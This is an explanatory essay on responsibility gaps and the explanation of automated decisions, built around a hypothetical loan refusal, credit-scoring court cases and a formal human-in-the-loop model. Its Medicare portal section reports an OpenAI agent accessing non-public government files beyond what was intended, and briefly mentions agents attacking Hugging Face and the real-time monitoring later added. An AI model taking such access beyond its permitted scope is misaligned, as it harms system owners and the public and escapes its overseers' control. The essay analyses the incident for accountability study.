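# Responsibility gaps in automated decisions and the explanation of their outputs

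## The people around an automated decision, and what responsibility and explanation mean

An automated decision system is software that produces or recommends a decision about a person or a situation, with or without human input. Banks use such systems to score credit applicants, hospitals to support diagnosis, and police forces to predict crime. When one of these decisions does harm, people ask why it was made and who is responsible. Both answers depend on what the people around the system could do. An organisation may leave the decision to the software or employ someone to check, complete or sign the output. That choice affects what there is to explain and who could have prevented the harm.

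Suppose a bank scores loan applications with software from a specialist company. A self-employed upholsterer asks for a loan to replace her van. She finishes a few large jobs a year, so her account shows several months with almost no income, but she earns enough over the whole year to make the repayments and qualify under the bank's lending rules. The model treats those months as a sign of unstable income and returns a score below the bank's cut-off. A loan officer signs the refusal. The refusal is wrongful because she would have received the loan if anyone had applied the bank's own rules correctly.

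The software company is the provider, the organisation that develops and supplies the system. It knows what data went into the model and, if it has tested for this, how often the score is wrong for the self-employed. It can retrain the model or warn its customers. But it has never heard of the upholsterer, and it may not know where the bank has set its cut-off.

The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. It chose the product and the cut-off, and it decides how many minutes an officer gets per file. Over a year, it could notice that it turns away an unusually large number of self-employed people, a pattern no single file would show.

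The loan officer is the operator, the person who reviews, completes or supervises the system's decisions. She has the tax return and the system's score in front of her. Whether she can change the result depends on the bank, which might require only a short note for an override, or might require a manager's approval that never comes. The upholsterer is the decision subject, the person the system and the bank are deciding about. She knows more about her income than any of the others but has the least power to change the decision. Nobody has told her that the empty months counted against her, so she doesn't know that a letter from her accountant might have helped.

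PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes a similar real case in Germany. In July 2018, an applicant asked the lender TeamBank for 5,000 euros. SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, sent the bank a score of 85.96%. TeamBank classed that as "significantly increased to high risk" and declined, although SCHUFA had no negative payment entry for the applicant, who had also met their mortgage commitments. SCHUFA kept the weights in its formula secret. TeamBank knew its own income checks and history of defaults. The applicant knew about the mortgage and received a general list of the types of data that go into scores.

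### Senses of responsibility

Asked who is responsible for the upholsterer's refusal, two people can give different answers without disagreeing, because the word has several senses. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, start from a taxonomy by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart and separate causal, role, legal and moral responsibility, then split the moral kind in two. That makes five:

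- Causal contribution. Someone is a cause if what she did was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. She need not be the only cause or the main one. The low score, the cut-off and the signature all pass this test.
- The duties of a role, meaning the tasks and the moral or legal obligations that come with a position, such as the officer's duty to check the file.
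- Answerability, which a person has when others may rightly ask her for reasons for an outcome, whether or not she is to blame. Porter and colleagues use the word attributability.
- Culpability, or deserving blame for a harm because of a fault of one's own. Porter and colleagues, who speak here of accountability, require everything that answerability requires and, on top of it, a failure to meet a moral duty or an expected standard of care.
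- Liability, a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty.

These can occur separately. The upholsterer's own empty months helped cause the refusal, but nobody would blame her for them. Suppose the officer read everything, knew she might be turning away someone who could repay, weighed the score against the tax return and made a reasonable judgement that turned out to be wrong. The officer is then answerable, because the upholsterer may fairly ask her why she signed, but she has a decent answer and so is not culpable.

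If she signed without opening the file, she is culpable. Yet the upholsterer might get the same loan from another bank that afternoon, and then she may have no loss for anyone to make good. In the law of negligence a claimant has to show a duty of care, a breach of it, and a harm that the breach caused and that falls within the scope of the duty. Without the harm there is blame and no liability. Liability without blame also exists. An employer can be liable for its employees' wrongs under the rule of vicarious liability, so a bank whose directors took every reasonable precaution may still have to pay for a careless officer. (Whether any such rule reaches a refused loan varies from country to country.)

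The distinction between answerability and culpability goes back to the philosopher Gary Watson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes his view that answerability concerns a person's relation to her own behaviour, while blame brings demands and possibly harsh treatment from other people, and so raises questions of fairness that answerability does not. In practice, a bank can ask its officer for her reasons, and learn something about how to prevent the next wrongful refusal, without deciding whether she deserves a reprimand.

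It also helps to say exactly what someone is responsible for. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier preprint of the same work, gives the example of a clinician who may be responsible for acting on a radiography system's diagnosis but not for the threshold at which its developers trained it to flag an image as high-risk. Likewise, the officer may be responsible for signing the letter, the bank for setting the cut-off, and the provider for choosing the data. Porter and colleagues also object to UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, under which responsibility and liability should "always" attach to people according to their role in the system's life cycle. They argue that an output can do harm without any role-holder having done wrong. On their account, holding a role is necessary for blame or liability but not sufficient.

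Having the final say on a decision does not settle who made it. Hirsch (2024), in *The credit scoring company must inform the persons concerned*, reports a December 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union that SCHUFA takes an automated decision when it produces a score, even though a bank makes the final decision on the loan. The court ruled this way partly because a low score led the bank to refuse in almost all cases, according to the case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*. That finding concerns causal contribution and does not by itself establish whether anyone at SCHUFA or the bank was at fault.

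### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for praising or blaming someone, as *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The person must have been able to influence what happened (the control condition) and must have known enough about what she was doing (the epistemic condition). Porter and colleagues require both for answerability as well as culpability. An officer who could neither see the error nor stop the letter is therefore not even answerable in their sense, though the bank may still send her to face the customer.

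In an influential account, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza tie control to responsiveness to reasons. A hypnotised person would do the same thing whatever reasons there were against it, and so lacks control. If the bank's software discards every override, no fact in the upholsterer's file can affect the refusal through the officer. If the software accepts overrides and she signs because it is nearly five o'clock, she has control and fails to use it. Fischer and Ravizza require that the process that produced her action was her own and responsive to reasons, but not that she could have done otherwise. Suppose an officer wrongly believes her override works, and signs because she dislikes lending to the self-employed. She had no control over the refusal, but she did control her signing and can be blamed for it.

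The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the epistemic condition with the case of John, who presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems not to be to blame. He may need to be aware of four things to be blameworthy: what he is doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences, and that he had an alternative. Philosophers dispute the last of these, and many require only that he could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. The loan officer knows that she is refusing a loan and can guess what a refusal does to a small business. But she may not know that this refusal is wrong because it rests on a misreading of seasonal income.

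Ignorance does not always excuse what a person does. John might have thrown away the gym's instruction booklet unread, and the officer might have deleted a memo warning that the score is unreliable for irregular earners. Most philosophers think that a person who is to blame for her ignorance is not fully excused by it. Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy have each put forward a version of an argument that poses a problem for this view. They argue that a person who acts in ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for an earlier act that left her ignorant. She is to blame for that earlier act only if she was aware at the time that it was wrong. If she was not, her blame must derive from a still earlier act. People rarely delete a memo fully aware that it is wrong to do so. If the argument is right, ignorance excuses many more people than we ordinarily think.

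Opponents reply that a person can be responsible without having the relevant knowledge consciously in mind when acting. A babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the wrong food still seems blameworthy. An officer who read the memo in spring and forgot it by autumn seems blameworthy in much the same way. An officer who never received it does not, and attention should turn to whoever at the bank failed to send it.

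These are all excuses, which apply to people who can be responsible but are not to blame in a particular case. Philosophers instead call someone exempt when nobody can reasonably demand better conduct of them, as with young children. Porter and colleagues exempt AI systems because these systems cannot choose to act otherwise, and add that no legal system treats them as persons. If the software is exempt and every human has an excuse, nobody is responsible for a harm for which it seems someone should be. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

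### Three kinds of explanation

When the upholsterer asks the bank to explain, the bank could give her any of three things that people call an explanation: an account of how the model computed its output, the reasons that would justify the output, or a record of who did what.

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, are mostly concerned with the computation. They set aside general descriptions of how a system works, which resemble a recipe for a cake, and define an explanation as a description, in terms a human can interpret, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. It should answer at least one of three questions. What were the main factors? (The empty months.) Would a change in one factor have changed the decision? (Yes: the same yearly income in twelve equal parts would have passed.) Why did two similar cases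 come out differently? (A salaried applicant with a slightly lower income got the loan, because his money arrived monthly.)

Every one of those answers could be accurate and the refusal still unjustified. Empty months are a poor reason to refuse someone whose yearly income covers the repayments. Conversely, the bank could write a respectable case for refusing her, perhaps about the state of the upholstery trade, that had nothing to do with the score. Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite psychological research in which people, too, gave inaccurate explanations of their decisions afterwards. That is one argument for keeping a record from the time of the decision, even if it includes no reasons: which version of the model ran, what score it returned, what the officer saw on her screen, whether she could override the score, and when she signed.

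Explanations take time, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that people demand them mainly when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, when someone can act on the answer, and when there is reason to suspect an error. The loan meets all three conditions, but each person involved needs something different from an explanation.

Before she signs, the officer needs justifying reasons, meaning the considerations for and against lending, in a form she can compare with the file. The model's formula would be of little use to her. It would help her to know which facts lowered the score, because a credit score is a prediction based on a comparison group, and people who are better risks than their group get scores that are too low. She has the applicant's tax return, so she is well placed to notice such cases.

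The applicant needs to know enough about the computation to contest it, but a case from Vienna shows how hard it is to find the right amount. A mobile operator refused a woman a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-assessment company, had rated her creditworthiness as too low. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and an Austrian court found this insufficient for her to understand the score. An expert appointed by another court then asked for much more, including the mathematical formula, the value she had received on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own.

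The Court of Justice held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The explanation must allow her to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A complex formula alone does not achieve that, but showing how different data would have changed the result can, according to the German advice article *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner*. For the upholsterer, one sentence saying that evenly spread income would have changed the result would be enough. She could then send her accounts and argue that empty months are a bad reason to refuse her.

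On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside four judgments in favour of people who wanted SCHUFA to explain their scores, because the lower court had not established whether they had suffered a disadvantage close in time to the score, as Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports. The judges did agree that SCHUFA's explanations from 2023 were inadequate. They also made it easier to prove that a score led to a refusal. If a claimant shows that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that a refusal followed soon after, courts will presume that the score was decisive, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil*, though SCHUFA can try to rebut this. Without the presumption, claimants would have to prove what happened inside a bank, which they can rarely see.

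How much more a court needs to know depends on the kind of liability. To find negligence, it must compare what the officer or the bank did with what a careful person would have done, so it needs their reasons. It may also need the computation to establish what caused the harm. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that under strict liability the defendant's explanation for its actions is irrelevant, because causing the injury is enough.

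The role an organisation gives the human changes both the explanation of a decision and who is responsible for it. If the bank has no officer, the computation covers most of what there is to explain about the refusal, and questions of control and knowledge go to the bank and the provider. If the officer can only stop a refusal, the explanation must include the fact that she didn't. If she makes the final choice, or exchanges several questions with the system before it produces a result, the explanation must also include her reasons, and the record has to show what her answers changed.

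## The argument that automated harm can leave nobody responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, in a paper of that name about machines that go on learning after they leave the factory. With an ordinary machine, the manual divides the responsibility. The manufacturer states how the machine behaves and is responsible if it behaves otherwise. An operator who ignores the manual is responsible for what follows. But nobody can write such a manual for a machine whose behaviour depends on data it has yet to encounter. The argument runs roughly like this:

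1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about what would happen.
2. The makers and users of a learning system cannot fully predict or control what it does.
3. The system cannot itself be responsible.
4. So learning systems can do harm for which nobody is responsible.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, describe the result as a dilemma in which a society must either do without learning systems or use them and stop holding people culpable for what the systems do. Matthias thought the first option unrealistic.

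The upholsterer's refusal is not yet a case of this kind, because the model misread irregular income from the start and the provider could have found the error by running last year's self-employed applicants through it. In a modified version of the case, the model adjusts itself every night to new repayment data, and the penalty for empty months first appeared the day before she applied. The provider had tested the model properly in January, when the penalty did not yet exist.

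In the best-known example, from *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. He stipulates that nothing malfunctioned. The aircraft identified the soldiers correctly and had reasons for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be a war criminal.

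Sparrow first considers blaming the programmers. If they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong people, the army accepted that risk. And a system built to choose for itself will sometimes choose things that its makers neither intended nor foresaw, so blaming them is a little like blaming parents for what their grown-up child does. The more the weapon decides for itself, the less fair it seems to blame the commander who sent it out for a particular decision. Armies do hold officers responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, but a shell doesn't choose its target. Sparrow argues that the machine can't be held responsible either, because holding someone responsible involves being able to punish them, and punishment makes little sense for a thing that cannot suffer. He also thinks that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes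 that armies should not use such weapons.

Sparrow's argument requires a weapon independent enough to relieve the commander of blame but unable to bear blame itself. Sparrow is aware of this and compares the weapon to a child soldier. It is unclear whether any machine fits this description, and a credit score certainly doesn't, because it has no orders to disobey and no motives. The bank therefore can't claim, as the commander could, that somebody else chose. It can only claim that it did not know, which brings the argument back to Matthias's second premise.

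### Four gaps

Matthias and Sparrow write mostly about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the gap in blame is only one of four responsibility gaps, that each has its own causes, and that even systems that do not learn can produce them.

A **culpability gap** exists when people contribute to an avoidable harm and each has a legitimate excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a crash involving a partly automated car. The driver, the manufacturer, its software suppliers, the other drivers whose data the system uses and the agencies that set standards and license drivers all contributed, and perhaps none of them could reasonably have predicted the crash. In the altered loan story, the provider tested the model in January, the bank relied on that test, and (let us suppose) the officer had no way to see that Wednesday's scores differed from Monday's. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci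 worry that people who can count on an excuse will take less care, and that victims will be less likely to receive compensation. Victims may also be angry and have no proper target for their anger. John Danaher, a legal philosopher, warned in 2016 that people in that position may look for a scapegoat.

A **moral accountability gap** exists when people can no longer explain their decisions to one another. Accountability here is close to answerability, whereas Porter and colleagues use the word to mean blame. The standard example is a doctor who cannot tell a patient why the system suggested a diagnosis. Similarly, the loan officer can tell the upholsterer that her score was low, but not why. The cause need not be technical, since a provider may understand its formula but keep it secret from the bank. This gap can also exist where blame is easy to assign, as when the officer signs without opening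 the file and so cannot explain the decision.

The **public accountability gap** concerns officials. Following the political scientist Mark Bovens, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci define public accountability as a relationship in which an official must explain her conduct to a forum that can question and judge her, with possible consequences. A private bank has no such relationship with the public, so suppose the upholsterer applies to a state loan scheme for small firms. Twenty years ago a civil servant would have read her application and used some discretion. Much of that discretion now belongs to the programmers who turned the scheme's rules into software and the analysts who chose the data, and they may work for a contractor. A parliamentary committee can summon the minister, but the minister doesn't know how the software works, and the contractor may know but decline to explain it. Santoni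 de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of American welfare systems whose private contractors could not or would not explain failures.

Those three gaps appear when someone looks back on a decision, whereas an **active responsibility gap** concerns what people do beforehand. It exists when those who design or use a system don't realise that they ought to prevent harm, or realise it but lack the ability or motivation to act. The provider's data scientist might believe that her job is accuracy across all applicants and that the self-employed are someone else's responsibility. The loan officer might know she should open the tax return but have four minutes per file and a manager who counts her overrides. This gap could exist for years at a bank even if, by luck, no refusal had yet gone wrong.

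Separating the gaps helps show what a proposed remedy would achieve. A fund that compensated every wrongly refused applicant would help the upholsterer financially, but the officer would still have no explanation for her, and the data scientist would have no more reason to think about the self-employed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "legal solutionism" for treating a change in liability rules as the whole answer. They have the same worry about explainable AI, and it presumably extends to the proposal to close the gap by adding a human who has an explanation.

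### Unpredictability as an excuse

Premise 1 requires only enough knowledge and control, so it isn't sufficient for premise 2 to be that nobody can fully predict a learning system. Owners are often to blame for what happens with a dog or a lorry on an icy road, though nobody can fully predict those either. The argument needs a stronger second premise, that makers and users lack the degree of knowledge and control that responsibility requires, and this will be true of only some systems.

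Critics can also place the blame earlier. The bank did not know on Wednesday that the model had begun to penalise empty months, but it knew when it bought the model that the weights would change every night. If it then ran the system for a year without comparing refusals across types of applicant, its fault lies in that choice, over which it had full control. Knowingly taking a risk can be a fault precisely because the risk is unpredictable. Even on the demanding view of Zimmerman, Rosen and Levy that blame for ignorance must go back to a knowing wrong, the directors could be blamed if they realised that they ought to be checking and decided not to spend the money.

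This answers a good deal of Matthias's argument, though probably not all of it. Suppose the bank did check, every month, and the penalty appeared and did its damage between two checks. If monthly checks were reasonable, the bank took an acceptable risk and was unlucky. There is then no earlier fault to find. And where there is an earlier fault, it may not match the harm very well. The directors who skipped the checks did the same thing whether the model went on to refuse one good applicant or ten thousand, so it isn't obvious how much of the result they deserve blame for. (The same problem arises with careless drivers, only some of whom hit anybody.)

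Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that some blameless harm remains but deny that it is a special problem. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and people accept this. Simpson and Müller argue that society should reduce both the overall risk from a technology and the risk to each person exposed to it, and demand that failures be as rare as technically feasible. If a system meets that standard and still does harm, then in their view nobody is culpable, and this is not a moral flaw in how responsibility works.

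Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they object that "reasonable precaution" is much less clearly defined for a learning system with several makers than for a bridge. They cite the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who argues that American law's usual assumptions about what a defendant intended or could foresee may not hold for systems with emergent behaviour. This objection seems right, but it shows only that standards are missing now, and bridge-building once lacked them too. If the gap exists because nobody has yet worked out how often a bank should check a self-adjusting score, then someone can work it out, and the gap will shrink as they do.

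### Three ways to be less worried

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap. He sees responsibility as a flexible set of practices, so when people can't respond to a harm in one way, they may still be able to respond in another. If nobody deserves blame, for example, someone can usually still explain the harm. He also questions premise 3, because some of the things people do to wrongdoers, such as demanding an explanation or correcting their behaviour, might reasonably extend to machines.

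The first part of this objection is fair against Matthias, who moves quickly from "nobody is to blame" to "nobody is responsible". It is weaker against Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who find that several kinds of responsibility can each fail. An opaque score may leave nobody able to explain the decision, as well as nobody to blame for it. The extension to machines is less convincing. The bank would have good reason to retrain the model, but it would have the same reason to replace a faulty lock, and retraining wouldn't give the upholsterer anyone to complain to.

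In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that there is no gap, because there is never a harm for which someone should be blamed but nobody can be. If a harm is blameless, no blame is missing. If it isn't, the blame belongs indirectly to the designers, manufacturers or regulators who let the risk get too high.

A defender of the gap would reply that a human officer who carelessly refused the upholsterer would have been to blame, but now that the bank has replaced the officer with software, nobody is to blame for the same loss. Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether the upholsterer was wronged by losing the loan or by somebody's careless treatment of her. A branch blown down in a storm can damage a van as much as a vandal can, yet nobody thinks that storms create responsibility gaps. The intuition persists for software because a bank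 chose to install it, whereas nobody chose the storm. On balance, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp seem to be right about the logic, but it doesn't follow that banks may replace people with software and do nothing further.

They do not think so either. They are concerned with what they call a control gap, where a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable because its behaviour falls short of the control a responsible person would exercise. They understand control as the reasons-responsiveness described by Fischer and Ravizza, which can be tested without deciding whom to blame. Suppose the upholsterer's yearly income doubled but arrived in the same irregular pattern. If her score barely changed, the model would be giving too little weight to a fact that ought to matter, and the people who build and regulate such models should correct it.

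Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks those who believe in gaps to say more precisely when they occur and why they would be bad. He argues that two worries, one about bad consequences and Sparrow's about just war, are less serious than they look. The problems that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci list are a useful test of his challenge. A strict liability rule could compensate victims without finding anyone at fault, and a company that has to pay for every harm has a reason to be careful whether or not anyone blames it. The remaining problem is the victims' sense that a wrong has gone unacknowledged, which is real but less serious than the end of moral responsibility.

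Danaher, who had earlier warned about scapegoats, argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some gaps are welcome. A doctor with one intensive-care bed and two patients who need it will do something terrible whichever patient she picks, and may live with it for decades. If a system makes the choice, nobody has to carry that burden. This is persuasive for a small class of decisions, although whoever chooses the system's criteria may still feel the burden. The argument doesn't apply to the upholsterer's loan, where the error was a failure to apply the bank's own rules. Those rules had a correct answer, so no tragic choice was needed.

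### Answering without fault

Maximilian Kiener, a philosopher in Hamburg, has developed an account of responsibility that suits cases where nobody can be found at fault. He calls it strict moral answerability, by analogy with strict liability in law. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe it as a responsibility to answer that a person has regardless of fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. They assign it to people who set an AI agent's rules in advance. It is "rationalistic", meaning that it consists in giving reasons, and "relational", meaning that the reasons are given to particular people.

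Kiener sets a lower bar for answerability than Porter and colleagues, who require control and knowledge. The bank in the altered story did not know about Tuesday's change and could not have stopped it that evening. But it had opportunities for precaution when it chose a self-adjusting model and decided how often to check it. On Kiener's view, it therefore owes the upholsterer an answer, even if it used those opportunities well. It might have to tell her what happened, what it had done to prevent this, why it had thought that was enough, and what it will now change. The officer had no such opportunity and so does not owe her an answer of this kind.

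The obvious objection is that strict answerability gives too little to someone who wants a person blamed. An apology and an account of the testing schedule are not much if the refusal ruined your business, and still less if the system was a weapon. Danaher's 2016 paper is about this mismatch between people's desire for retribution and the lack of anyone who deserves it. Companies might even come to prefer strict answerability, because a polite statement from a senior manager does them less harm than a finding of negligence.

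This argument is partly right. But if nobody deserves blame, it would be unjust to blame anyone, even when a person demands it, and no theory of responsibility should justify doing so. People usually find out whether someone deserves blame from the answer they are given. The upholsterer, or a court, could use the bank's account of its monthly checks to decide that the bank should have checked more often. The company's polite statement is therefore dangerous mainly if people stop inquiring once they have it.

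### Nobody responsible, or too many people

Some cases look like responsibility gaps because many people are involved. Suppose the provider knew that its score was unreliable for the self-employed but mentioned this only on page 40 of the manual. The bank received the manual and still allowed its officers only four minutes per file. The officer had time to open the tax return that day but didn't. When the upholsterer complains, each of them blames the other two. To her, this looks the same as a gap, but all three had enough knowledge and control to prevent the refusal, and all three are at fault.

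In *AI and Responsibility: No Gap, but Abundance* (2025), Kiener argues that the harms people describe as gaps typically have many responsible parties, and that the difficulty lies in dealing with them all. Older writing on what political theorists call the problem of many hands covers both possibilities. In a large organisation, a harm can result from many small contributions that are each innocent, or several people can be guilty but hard to identify because the others were also involved.

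The difference matters because the two situations call for different remedies. In the original story, where the provider, the bank and the officer were all at fault, better records would help the upholsterer greatly because she could show what each of them knew. In the altered story, perfect records would only confirm that everyone had behaved reasonably, so she would need a rule that compensates her even when nobody is at fault, or a bank that checks more often than has so far seemed necessary. The only way to tell the two situations apart is to ask what each party knew and could have done, and it is easy to declare a responsibility gap before anyone has done this.

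### The Medicare portal

These positions can also be applied to a real incident. In June 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, opened non-public files on a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending while it was evaluating an unreleased model. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "our models took actions we did not intend" and that it found no evidence of access to patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct implications minor.

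OpenAI had built the agent and was running it, so it was both provider and deployer. This removes the usual argument between a supplier and its customer over who is responsible. But Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, also contributed, because it ran a portal that the agent could get into and did not notice that the agent had done so.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered for the company before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon began with an apology and described the breaches as accidental. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as saying that the breach "should not have happened". He admitted most clearly that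 OpenAI's response afterwards "was not good enough" and that it "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

The access and the delay in reporting it are separate outcomes, and there is no responsibility gap for the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August and wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days later. No learning system was responsible for those 29 days, because people at the company knew what had happened and could have sent the email at any time. Kwon said they wanted to establish more of the facts first and thought of it as a technical matter for technical staff. Even if those reasons were poor, as he apparently now thinks, the control and epistemic conditions were plainly met.

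Responsibility for the access is harder to establish. OpenAI did not intend it and may not have predicted it, but responsibility doesn't require intending or predicting the exact act. It depends on whether a careful company would have expected an agent with internet access to go somewhere it shouldn't, and would have watched for it. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet, and that this had enabled it to warn the state government of New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours. So the precaution was feasible by October, which is some evidence that it was feasible in June, and weaker evidence that leaving it out in June was negligent. The much larger attack by OpenAI's agents on the technology company Hugging Face, which might have served as a warning, only came in July.

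No authority appears to have found anyone culpable. The Australian Federal Police said in early November that it had received no formal report of a crime, had opened no criminal investigation and saw no need for further action at that stage, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution. When journalists asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

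This is not a confirmed responsibility gap, because no criminal investigation has examined whether anyone at OpenAI met the conditions for blame. Kwon's appearance fits Kiener's account much better, because OpenAI had an opportunity to take precautions and sent Kwon to give reasons, apologise and describe changes without any finding of fault. The calls for prosecution show how unsatisfying some people find that. Strict answerability can still contribute something, because anyone who wants to argue that the company was negligent can now cite the admissions about the delay.

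The Australian government's own conduct also raised questions. Documents it released on 23 November, at the request of Senator Fatima Payman, show that OpenAI's email sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox meant for tips from the public, and that nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. The government has not released the full report of the review it ordered, apparently for reasons of national security. That decision restricts public accountability, but it has nothing to do with an opaque model.

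On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is to consider reforms to the criminal law, and the options include an offence of "failure to prevent", which would apply when an AI model engages in harmful conduct and the company that developed it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent that conduct. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The offence would largely avoid Matthias's second premise, since prosecutors would presumably have to show which reasonable steps the company had skipped, rather than that it could have predicted the particular act. A company that had taken every reasonable step would commit no offence, so some harm would still be nobody's fault, as Simpson and Müller accept. Somebody would also have to decide which steps are reasonable. The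 government has promised only to consider the offence, and expects to introduce its wider AI standards to parliament in 2027.

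## Kinds of human involvement in an automated decision

Three banks turn down the upholsterer. At the first, the software writes the refusal, and an officer can stop it before it goes out. At the second, the software collects the papers and an officer decides. At the third, the software and an officer exchange questions and answers about her income until they reach a result. Each bank can truthfully say that it keeps a "human in the loop", but the phrase doesn't specify which of the officers could have approved the loan. Without knowing that, nobody can tell whether an officer met the control condition.

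Engineers say a human is "on the loop" if they supervise the system and step in when necessary, "out of the loop" if they have no part in its operation, and "in command" if they decide in general terms how it works. Some researchers also use "human in the loop" for people who label training data, long before anyone applies for a loan. These phrases are all metaphors, so two people could agree about everything the first bank's officer does and still disagree about whether she is in the loop or on it.

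### A program that asks for help

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) replaces the "human in the loop" metaphor with definitions from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a program can solve at all. The peer-reviewed version appeared in 2026 at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

The starting point is the oracle machine, an ordinary program that can also write down a question, pause, receive an answer from an outside source called the oracle, and carry on with that answer. The program has no instructions for working out what the oracle will reply, and has to use whatever it gets. The definition in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the machine one tape for questions and another for answers, and counts each query as a single step of computation.

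Mathematicians use oracles to study how problems depend on one another. They ask whether a program could solve problem B if an oracle supplied the answers to problem A. Chiodo and colleagues put a person in the oracle's place. They separate the program, T, from the function f that gives the oracle's answer to each question. At the bank, T is the software and the procedure around it, and f is the loan officer. If a colleague covers for her, f changes and T stays the same. The bank and the provider design T, but they don't determine the officer's answers.

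A mathematical function can represent a loan officer even if she might answer the same question differently on Monday and on Friday. Chiodo and colleagues point out that f can depend on the time of day, and they cite a study in which radiologists judged prostate scans more pessimistically as the day went on. The answers can also come from several people. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) lets the oracle, which can stand for human judgement, answer at random, so the same question can get two different replies. The omission of effort is a more serious problem than inconsistency, because an answer counts as one step whether it takes the officer four minutes or four days.

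### Real queries

A program can prompt a person for an answer and then not use it, so Chiodo and colleagues count only what they call real queries. A query is real if the program can take different paths depending on the answer and more than one output is possible afterwards.

The person can also reply with an emergency stop, which halts the program with no output. Chiodo and colleagues do not count "no output" as one of the outcomes, so being able to stop the program does not make a query real. They do count interventions that the program never requested, because who started the exchange makes no difference to the computation.

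Their example is a program that has to guess a whole number n. The program is given that n is the sum of two whole numbers, m and k, but has no other information about either. It first queries whether m is even. The answer alone doesn't help, because n could still be any whole number, so this is not a real query. The program then queries whether k is even. The two answers together show whether n is even, which rules out half of all whole numbers, so the query about k is real. Without the earlier query about m, it would have been useless too.

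Whether a query is real therefore depends on the whole computation, and nobody can tell from the question's wording. An auditor who tests a bank's software one question at a time might recommend deleting every question that changes nothing. In the integer example, she would delete the question about m, which would make the question about k useless.

The formal definition and the simpler version also treat this example differently. After the question about m, the program can go two ways and many outputs are still possible, so the question seems to count as real under the formal wording. Only the simpler test, whether the answer changes the set of possible outputs, excludes it as Chiodo and colleagues intend. That test has an awkward consequence when there are only two outcomes. If the software can only lend or refuse, a query is real only if at least one answer to it would settle the decision.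 An answer that took the upholsterer from almost certain refusal to almost certain approval would not make the query real if both outcomes remained possible, because the test ignores how likely each outcome is.

### The loan decision built three ways

The first bank uses trivial monitoring, in which a human answers the system's prompts but can't change the result it computes. When the software computes a refusal, the officer can press "proceed" to send it or "stop" to send nothing, but neither produces a loan. Mathematically, the software computes a total function, a rule that assigns an output to every possible input. The result depends only on the application. Another officer might stop different letters but couldn't change their contents.

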